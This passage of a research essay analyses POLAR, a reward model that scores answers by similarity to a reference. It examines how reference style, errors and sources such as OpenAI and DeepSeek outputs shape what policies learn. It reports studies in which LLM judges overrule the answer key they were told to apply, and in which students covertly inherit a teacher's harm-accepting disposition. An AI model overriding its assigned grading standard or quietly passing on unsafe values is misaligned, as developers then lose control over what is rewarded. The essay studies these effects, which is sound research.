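| Reasoned, counts two but answers three | −8.20 |
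| Reasoned, counts three but answers two | −8.35 |
| Reasoned, counts two and answers two | −9.70 |
| Short, wrong | −10.17 |

Averaging over the two references shrinks the gap between the two correct answers to 1.2 points, and the lower of them now scores 4.0 points above the best faulty answer. That lead was 2.8 points with one reference alone and 0.4 with the other. Averaging cancels much of the reward for style because the references differ in style, but it keeps the reward for the right number because both contain it.

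Using several references helps only if they differ. Shi and colleagues had each judge compare a pair of answers several times, with a reference from a different leading model each time, and took the majority verdict. On four of their datasets, this raised agreement with people from 78.2% to 78.9% for RefEval, which judges quality with the reference as an aid, and from 77.0% to 77.9% for RefMatch, which judges similarity to the reference. In a separate comparison using RefEval, agreement was 81.4% with one reference, 82.2% with three and 82.3% with five. The small gains suggest that the leading models' answers had much in common, perhaps including their mistakes.

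Combining the references in one prompt worked less well. When judges saw three references together and chose the answer with the greater overall similarity, agreement was 76.2%. When they chose the answer that best matched any one of the three, it was 74.8%. POLAR reads only one reference at a time, so a developer would have to combine separate scores, which takes one pass through the network for each reference.

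Another option is to rewrite the reference for each candidate answer, as in RevisEval, an earlier method that Shi and colleagues cite. If the rewritten reference matches the candidate's style but keeps the original facts, a difference in score should mostly reflect the facts. During training, however, a language model would have to rewrite the reference for every answer the policy produces.

Dou and colleagues ran preliminary trials using references from other prompts that involved similar reasoning, and POLAR still scored correct answers higher. This would be strong evidence that POLAR's score follows quality. A reference that counts the e's in "cheese" can show what a clear count looks like, but not how many r's are in "strawberry". To rank an answer of three above an answer of two, POLAR would have to get the number from its own weights or check the candidate's counting.

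They give no figures for this finding, though, and don't describe the setup. POLAR normally reads the same prompt before both the reference and the candidate, so it matters whether the borrowed reference came with its own prompt. A simple control would be to score the same answers against an unrelated reference. If correct answers still scored higher, that preference would come from general knowledge of quality, like an absolute preference model's, and wouldn't require the similar reasoning in the borrowed reference.

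### Wrong and incomplete references

Deliberately wrong references give a clearer test, because an answer that matches the reference is then incorrect. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 13 language models acting as judges. They took factual questions from four datasets and replaced each correct reference with a wrong one. For example, they replaced the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon with either a random person from the same dataset or another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann, whom GPT-5 had suggested as a plausible substitute.

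For each question, Lee and colleagues wrote one candidate answer that agreed with the original reference and another that agreed with the wrong reference. The judges graded both candidates against each reference and were told to mark whether the candidate agreed with it. By this standard, when the reference was wrong, a judge that followed only the reference would always be right, while a judge that followed only its own correct knowledge would always be wrong.

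The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on SciQ, a set of science questions.

| Judge | Original reference | Random wrong reference | Original reference, plausible set | Plausible wrong reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 92.0 | 78.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7 | 35.1 | 84.7 | 69.1 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 99.1 | 77.1 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 91.7 | 72.6 |
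| Qwen-3-30B, thinking version | 99.0 | 85.2 | 99.2 | 95.7 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 99.4 | 98.1 |

Most judges often overruled a reference they had reason to disbelieve, mainly by rejecting candidates that matched it. When Lee and colleagues instead chose replacement references that agreed with a judge's beliefs, the drop in accuracy nearly disappeared, so the judges were capable of following the instructions. The drop was larger when the wrong reference named a famous person.

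Lee and colleagues write that all the judges showed substantial drops, but GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. They also found that larger models were not reliably better. The thinking version of Qwen-3-30B lost far less than the ordinary version, so how a judge is trained may matter more than its size.

A judge that is supposed to apply someone else's answer key fails when it overrules the reference. In a reward model, overruling the reference could be an advantage, because it would protect the policy from mistakes in the references. But if the grader corrects the references, the developer no longer has complete control through them.

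POLAR's score could follow either quality or resemblance. Its pre-training rewarded agreement with the reference's author whether the author was right or wrong, which should make it favor answers that match a false reference. During fine-tuning, the reference was always the answer that people had ranked highest, so POLAR got little training in when to discount one. But its underlying language model has factual knowledge, and the rankings may have taught POLAR to use it. The simplest check would be to give POLAR a reference stating that "strawberry" has two r's and see whether it scores "two" or "three" higher.

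Incomplete references are probably more common than wrong ones. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection (2026)* checks judges that marked 624 open-ended answers as right or wrong using only references. The judges wrongly accepted 5 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. For factual questions like these, a match with the reference is good evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it's wrong. A reward based on closeness treats both as equally informative, so it would penalise many correct answers for containing something the reference left out.

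Shi and colleagues measured how repairing references affected judgments on 319 pairs in which the worse answer had been made to look attractive. With GPT-4o's references, RefMatch raised the weaker judges' agreement with people on these pairs from 67.8% to 74.1%, so comparing answers with a reference can expose a bad answer that looks good. When GPT-4o was the judge, RefMatch lowered agreement from 85.4% to 84.2%.

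Without seeing the candidate answers, one of the researchers then revised the references for 23 pairs that GPT-4o had judged wrongly. GPT-4o's agreement rose to 85.9% with RefMatch, just above its score without references. With RefEval, it rose from 86.8% to 88.4%, a net gain of about five pairs. Three other judges also improved. Better references helped both methods, but most of the 23 errors remained after the revision, so they probably had other causes.

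### An experiment to separate the two

The published results don't show whether the score follows quality or resemblance, because the references are nearly always good. A direct experiment would keep the answers fixed and vary the references. For each of 200 factual questions, researchers could write four answers, one for each combination of a right or wrong claim and a short or reasoned style. They would write four references with the same combinations, but in different words so that no answer was a copy. Scoring every answer against every reference for the same question would take 3,200 passes through POLAR, which is very little computing.

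A simple model of the results would be

$$r(x,\tau^*,\tau) = a(x,\tau^*) + b\,[\tau \text{ is correct}] + c\,[\tau \text{ and } \tau^* \text{ make the same claim}] + s\,[\tau \text{ and } \tau^* \text{ have the same style}],$$

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it isn't. The term $a$ absorbs the shifting zero point. The coefficient $b$ measures how much POLAR rewards correctness itself, while $c$ and $s$ measure how much it rewards agreement with the reference in content and in style.

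When the reference is correct, a right answer outscores a wrong one in the same style by $b + c$, where $b$ is the weight on correctness and $c$ is the weight on agreement with the reference. The two weights can't be estimated separately from this case alone. When the reference makes the same false claim as the wrong answer, the lead is $b - c$. If right answers led by 6 points in the first case and trailed by 2 in the second, $b$ would be 2 and $c$ would be 4. POLAR's score would then depend partly on correctness, but twice as much on agreement with the reference.

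The strawberry scores give a rough estimate of $s$ because their two references differ in style. The estimate is 5.9 points for the correct answers, which is inflated because one of them is a copy of a reference, and 1.9 points for the answers with both the wrong count and the wrong result. The reward for style may therefore depend on whether the content is right, and a full analysis would have to account for that.

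Questions of value need a separate test set because they may have no correct answer. Suppose someone asks whether to tell a friend that her business plan is weak. One answer recommends frankness and another recommends tact, and a panel of people with mixed views rates them equally well argued. If POLAR scored quality alone, changing the reference from frank to tactful would not change the gap between the two answers' scores. If the gap reversed, the reference would determine which value POLAR rewards.

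Researchers could score the same answers with POLAR's base checkpoint, an absolute preference model and an embedding model. Comparing the base and fine-tuned checkpoints would show whether training on human rankings made POLAR's scores depend on correctness or only changed which kinds of resemblance it rewards. Researchers could also have experts improve some of the references, then compare the scores of the improved versions with those of paraphrases of the originals. This would test whether POLAR can reward an answer for being better than its reference, without the unfair advantage that exact copies would have.

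Tests on fixed answers can't show how the reward behaves in training, and accuracy on preference tests has predicted that poorly. A second stage would train copies of one policy on the same prompts, replacing 10% of the references with wrong ones in some runs, then test the copies on new questions about the same facts. If the policies trained with wrong references learned the errors, POLAR would have passed them on. If those policies stayed accurate, either POLAR had scored correct answers higher despite the wrong references, or the effect of the correct references had outweighed that of the wrong ones. POLAR's scores on the affected prompts would show which.

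## Who decides what is preferred

If POLAR favours frank answers when the reference is frank and tactful answers when it is tactful, whoever supplies the references decides which kind the policy learns to give. Although nobody labelled the 3.6 trillion pre-training tokens as good or bad, people made other choices about the pre-training that affect what POLAR rewards, and some of those choices are harder to reverse than a preference label. Dou and colleagues nonetheless present the pre-training as free of such decisions.

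### The argument from opposite criteria

Dou and colleagues leave criteria out of pre-training because many come in opposing pairs, such as brevity and thoroughness, that rank answers in reverse order. If half the users want brevity, half want thoroughness, and the two rewards are exact opposites, every answer has an average reward of zero. Listing all possible criteria would not help, because the list would include both criteria in each pair.

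This is a good argument against a built-in preference for short answers. It is a weaker argument against built-in preferences in general, because some criteria, such as accuracy, have opposites that hardly anyone wants.

The argument also applies to POLAR's own criterion. POLAR ranks answers by closeness to the reference, but they could instead be ranked by distance from it. A novelist who wants a fresh plot might show the model last year's story as an example of what to avoid.

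Judging closeness also requires its own standard, because two texts can be alike in one respect and different in another. Suppose the reference is short and frank, one candidate is short and tactful, and another is long and frank. Which candidate is closer depends on whether length or frankness counts for more.

During pre-training, the pool of policies settles this. Suppose half the policies in a large pool write short answers 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Independently of length, half are frank 60% of the time and half 40%. After a short reference, the probability that the same author's next answer is also short is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. After a frank reference, the probability of another frank answer is only $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$. In the ideal POLAR score, the two kinds of match are then worth

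$$\log\frac{0.82}{0.18} = 1.52 \;\text{ (length)}, \qquad \log\frac{0.52}{0.48} = 0.08 \;\text{ (frankness)}.$$

The short, tactful candidate wins by 1.44. If the pool's policies differed mainly in frankness, the long, frank candidate could win instead. Whoever assembles the pool can therefore make length matter more than frankness, even if nobody decides that it should.

### How training pairs determine a reward

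An experiment with images shows how much the choice of training examples can matter even when a reward model isn't trained on human preference labels. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, built a reward model that scores descriptions of pictures. They kept the weights of an existing vision-language model fixed and trained only a small linear head on top. The head learned to score a caption from the web above an altered copy in which, for example, a red fence had become blue. The researchers used human preference labels only to choose which layer of the network the head should read.

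They show that, under idealised conditions, the best score for such a model is

$$s^*(x, y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{\bar q(y \mid x)} + C,$$

where $x$ is the image and its prompt, $p$ is the distribution of original captions, $\bar q$ is the distribution of altered ones, and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. Like POLAR's ideal score, this log ratio depends on the negative examples.

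To test this, Li and colleagues used a separate model, CLIP, to measure how much each edit reduced the match between caption and image. They trained one head on the quarter of altered captions with the largest reductions and another on the quarter with the smallest. The table gives each head's accuracy in per cent.

| Test | One head | The other head |
|---|---|---|
| Multimodal RewardBench, five categories | 59.7 | 60.3 |
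| VL-RewardBench, detecting hallucinations | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| VL-RewardBench, reasoning | 63.4 | 56.8 |

The heads scored almost the same on the first benchmark but had learned different things. A developer who looked only at that benchmark would have had no reason to think the choice of edits mattered.

Li and colleagues trained a head to prefer human captions to a model's captions of the same images, and it scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, below chance. Human and model captions differ in length and style as well as accuracy, and the head could learn any of these differences. POLAR's pre-training also uses differences between authors, but the smaller POLAR predicted human rankings better than chance after pre-training alone. However, it had the advantage of a reference answer that people had ranked highest.

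Both the training pairs and the underlying network affect what a reward model learns. The smallest model's head and a larger model's head had opposite preferences about length, even though their training pairs were made with the same method of altering captions. POLAR's underlying network was an InternLM language model.

### Where people made the choices

Four decisions strongly affect which responses a policy trained with POLAR tends to produce. Dou and colleagues disclose more about some of these decisions than others, and some would be easier for another developer to change.

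| Decision | Who made it | What the paper discloses | How to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which policies to tell apart | Dou and colleagues | The name of every base and chat model | Repeat the pre-training, at about 160,000 chip-hours for POLAR-7B |
| How to rank the fine-tuning answers | Company staff | Their relevant expertise and standard pay, but not their number or how often they disagreed | Collect new rankings and fine-tune the base checkpoint, at about 8 chip-hours |
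| Which prompts to use | Dou and colleagues, mostly from public datasets | The main datasets | Choose other prompts |
| Which references to use in reinforcement learning | Dou and colleagues, who took them from OpenAI and DeepSeek models | The four models and the random choice between them | Supply other references |

The pool of policies is the least obvious source of values and the hardest to change. Dou and colleagues chose policies that differed in their pre-training data and gave diverse responses. Of the 184 policies, 100 are InternLM models or checkpoints, 44 are Qwen models, and 15 are from Meta or Google. If the researchers drew pairs uniformly from the 131 policies that wrote nearly all the text, only about 12% of the comparisons were between an American company's model and a Chinese developer's. POLAR would then have been trained far more to distinguish stages of InternLM's training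 than to detect any differences in outlook between American and Chinese models.

The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) distinguishes two forms of human influence on rewards. When a rule compares an answer with a known result, the influence comes through the target attached to each task, whereas training a reward model on preferences turns human judgments into a reusable evaluator. POLAR combines both, since the staff's rankings shape the evaluator and each prompt has its own target, but no person wrote the targets in Dou and colleagues' experiments.

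### Two companies behind 1.25 million references

For each of the 1.25 million reinforcement learning prompts, Dou and colleagues chose GPT-4o, OpenAI o1, DeepSeek-R1 or DeepSeek-V3 at random to write the reference. They emphasise that they built this dataset "entirely without the involvement of human annotators". If each model was equally likely, OpenAI and DeepSeek each supplied about 625,000 references. The two companies' earlier decisions about what their models should refuse, how cautious they should sound and how they should discuss politics therefore became part of the target.

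Some of those decisions are well documented. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) examined DeepSeek-R1's answers on the 99 topics it censored most often, including the Hong Kong protests and labour rights movements. For nearly all of them, relevant keywords appeared more often in the model's reasoning than in its final answer. A reference taken from these final answers would have the same omissions, and a candidate that discussed the missing material would be less like the reference.

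*R1dacted* (2025) ran a similar test, using 10,030 prompts on sensitive topics, on six smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on about 800,000 samples from R1. According to the paper, some censored answers plausibly entered the training samples, although they would have been a very small share. Censored answers are probably also a very small share of POLAR's references, because most of the prompts came from general datasets of questions and conversations. POLAR's fine-tuning might also counteract some omissions if the staff ranked evasive answers low.

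The paper's impact statement ends, "We do not see any negative societal impacts of this work." It doesn't mention that a policy might take on the values of the models that wrote its references. Whether that would be harmful depends on the values and on who uses the policy, but a developer can judge this only after recognising the possibility.

Companies also disagree about who may use their models' outputs to train other models, a practice usually called distillation. When Dou and colleagues released POLAR in July 2025, OpenAI's terms of use prohibited customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. DeepSeek had released R1 under a licence that allowed distillation. In January 2025, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. If that was correct, POLAR's two sources of references were not fully independent.

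The POLAR paper's licence section covers benchmarks and rival reward models, but not the terms for using text from GPT-4o or o1. A ban on any use of a model's output would seem to cover using it as reference answers for a reward model, as well as training another model to imitate it. Such terms limit whose answers a developer can use as references, so open models with permissive licences may supply more of them simply because their use is allowed.

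### What students take from their teachers

These choices matter mainly because a policy may learn values as well as skills from the references. Experiments on distillation suggest that student models learn some of their teacher's values, even from answers that don't mention those values.

The clearest evidence comes from Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*. They made two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing and one less willing to risk human harm for a business goal. Both versions then answered science and reasoning questions unrelated to safety. They kept only correct answers to questions that all versions could solve, and trained smaller student models on them. They then gave the students decisions where achieving a goal risked human harm.

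Qwen2.5-7B avoided the harmful action in 31.0% of cases after learning from the harm-accepting teacher and in 58.7% after learning from the harm-avoiding one. For Granite-4.1-8B, from a different model family, the figures were 28.1% and 51.5%. The training answers were correct in both cases, so checking them for accuracy would not have revealed the difference.

The teachers would have chosen different next words at only about 2% of positions in these answers, and the words were often ordinary ones, such as "hold" or "rather". Leaving those positions out of training reduced the gap between the two Granite students by 59% and between the two Qwen students by 29%. Having another model rewrite the answers didn't remove the effect and sometimes introduced another shift. Later preference training made students more harm-avoidant, but those taught by the harm-accepting teacher remained less so than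 those taught by the unmodified one.

Tang and Yen also ran an experiment closer to POLAR's use in reinforcement learning, in which the students wrote their own answers and the teacher only scored them. Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 28.4% of cases when the harm-accepting teacher scored it and 35.8% when the harm-avoiding teacher did. The figures for Granite were 33.4% and 42.5%. A grader can therefore pass on a disposition without giving the student any text to copy. But these scores came from the teacher's probabilities for the student's words, which contain much more information than POLAR's single number for a whole answer, so the effect may be weaker with POLAR.

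Opinions can pass to student models in a similar way. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained teacher models to favour one demographic group's survey answers over another's. Student models from three families then learned from the teachers' outputs on ordinary tasks, which included no explicit opinion questions, and still took on the teachers' preferences.

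Models that process images show related effects. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained a student on outputs from a teacher that preferred pandas, then compared its wording and a control student's with the teacher's, excluding the animals' names. In 334 cases where the teacher and both students picked the same image, the trained student's wording was closer to the teacher's in 168, the control's was closer in 71, and 95 were ties. *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026) also found that students inherited a teacher's biases and failures when they learned from its feedback on their own answers.

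A larger dataset doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) explains that a student trained to match a teacher's predictions can inherit the teacher's systematic errors even with abundant data, because every new example contains the same error. In POLAR's case, using four models could cancel errors peculiar to one of them, but not errors they share.

Inheritance varies widely, though. Tang and Yen found weaker effects with a teacher from the Mistral family and no consistent effect on two tests of whether students refuse harmful requests. According to *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025), students can amplify a bias that remains in the teacher, but often disagree with the teacher on unfamiliar data. Inspecting the teacher is therefore useful but can't replace testing the trained policy.

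### Does the person who picks the reference decide?

The case for saying that reference writers decide what is preferred is strongest when a question has several good answers that express different values. If two developers started with the same policy, prompts and copy of POLAR but used different references, any consistent difference between their trained policies would come from the references. POLAR's staff ranked answers to 150,000 prompts, but they had no influence on the references for the other 1.25 million. In the ideal case of imitation learning, the policy would end up answering those prompts as the reference writers do.

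The best reply is that fine-tuning has already determined which differences count. Suppose the staff usually preferred tactful answers, and POLAR learned to give them $b$ extra points whatever the reference. Suppose also that matching the reference's tone is worth $c$ points. With a frank reference, a frank answer leads a tactful one by

$$c - b.$$

If $b$ is 3 and $c$ is 2, the reference narrows the gap, but the tactful answer still wins by one point and the staff's preference prevails. If $b$ is 2 and $c$ is 3, the frank answer wins, and the preference of the person who chose the reference prevails. Whose preference prevails can differ by subject. The strawberry example suggests that the reference can outweigh any built-in preference about how much reasoning to show, but there are no comparable scores for questions of value.

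References are also easier to inspect and challenge than the standard encoded in an absolute preference model's weights. A user or community could supply its own references without training a new reward model.

PARED is the nearest test of this idea. Wiliński and colleagues told a single policy whether it was addressing an adult or a child. After SFT and then PARED with 4,000 demonstrations, the policy beat the original Qwen model in 80.1% of decided comparisons for adults and 91.5% for children. With only 500 demonstrations, the combined figure was 65.5%, versus 57.9% for SFT alone. That is encouraging for a small community that can write hundreds of examples but not a million. However, the two audiences needed different kinds of answers but did not hold opposed beliefs, and no actual adults or children wrote the demonstrations.

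A community could also write a short statement of its values and ask a language model to turn it into references. This would cost much less, but on anything the statement did not cover, the references would reflect the model's own values. Readers could check for this only if the developer published the references. People who use the finished policy never see the references and can't replace them without retraining the policy.

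The reply therefore shows that the person who picks the references doesn't have complete control, but not that users have gained any. In practice, the developer who runs the training controls the references, though the terms of use for other companies' models limit the options.

### Combining references that disagree

A developer who wants to represent several groups might mix their references. Suppose 60% of the references are frank and 40% tactful, with nothing in the prompts to indicate which is which. If an answer earns +1 for matching the reference's tone and −1 for not matching it, frank answers earn $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$ on average and tactful ones −0.2. For an initial policy that is equally likely to give either, the best policy under a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.1$ has odds of

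$$\exp\!\left(\frac{0.2 - (-0.2)}{0.1}\right) \approx 55 \text{ to } 1$$

in favour of frankness. A 60% majority among the references becomes about 98% of the answers. SFT would in principle reproduce the 60:40 split, because it raises the probability of each reference in proportion to how often it appears.

Liu and colleagues found that real training exaggerates majorities even with SFT. They used survey questions whose majority answer differed between two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. For each pair of groups, they built 11 training sets, raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. They trained three base models with SFT alone or with SFT followed by DPO, GRPO, or both in either order.

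On questions covered in training, all five sequences of methods produced models that were more one-sided than their data. Sequences that ended in GRPO exaggerated least, and having the models reason before answering largely removed the effect. On new questions, the models' answers still moved towards the group with the larger share, but less.

Undoing a preference was sometimes harder than creating it. A second round of SFT on balanced data restored an even split whatever the model had preferred before. DPO needed a clear majority of opposing answers to correct a strong preference. With GRPO, some models never reached an even split, whatever the mixture. GRPO learns by comparing the model's own answers, so it learns little when nearly all of them express the same opinion. Reinforcement learning with POLAR could have a similar problem, because a policy that never writes a tactful answer can't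 earn a reward for one. New references then couldn't easily reverse the choice made by the initial policy's developer.

Another option is to score each answer against references from both groups and combine the results. The invented scores below show why the method of combining them matters.

| Answer | Frank reference | Tactful reference | Average | Better of the two | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
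| Frank | −1 | −9 | −5 | −1 | −9 |
| Tactful | −9 | −1 | −5 | −1 | −9 |
| Compromise | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |

Taking the average or the worse score favours the compromise, while taking the better score favours either one-sided answer. If the developer gave the frank group 70% of the weight, the frank answer's average would rise to −3.4 and beat the compromise. Someone has to choose between these rules, and in doing so takes a position on whether disagreement should lead to compromise, variety or majority rule.

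POLAR's shifting zero point adds a technical difficulty. If every score against the tactful reference were five points higher, the averages would all rise equally and keep their order. But the tactful answer would now have the highest "better" score, at +4, even though its quality had not changed. A developer would need to put the scores on a common scale before using either of the last two columns. Even the average can favour one group if that group's references produce larger score differences between candidates.

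PARED kept the groups separate, so it didn't have to combine their preferences. This approach works when the policy can identify which group it is addressing and each group can have its own answer. It doesn't resolve whether the policy should refuse a request that one group considers dangerous and another harmless when the answer would affect both.

### Training on opposed values

Neither Dou and colleagues nor InternLM has published an experiment that trains policies with POLAR on references expressing opposing values. Their 20 benchmarks don't measure political opinions or refusals. It is therefore unknown whether the four policies they trained moved towards the views of OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models or those of the staff who ranked the fine-tuning answers.

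Researchers could test this with Liu and colleagues' survey questions. They could train one copy of a policy on references that argue for one group's majority answer, another on references for the opposing answer, and a third on an even mixture, then question all three about topics the training hadn't covered. They would run the experiment with both POLAR's fine-tuned checkpoint and its base checkpoint. If the policies followed their references only with the base checkpoint, the staff's rankings would have overridden the references. If they followed their references with both, whoever supplied the references would have decided what the policies came to prefer.
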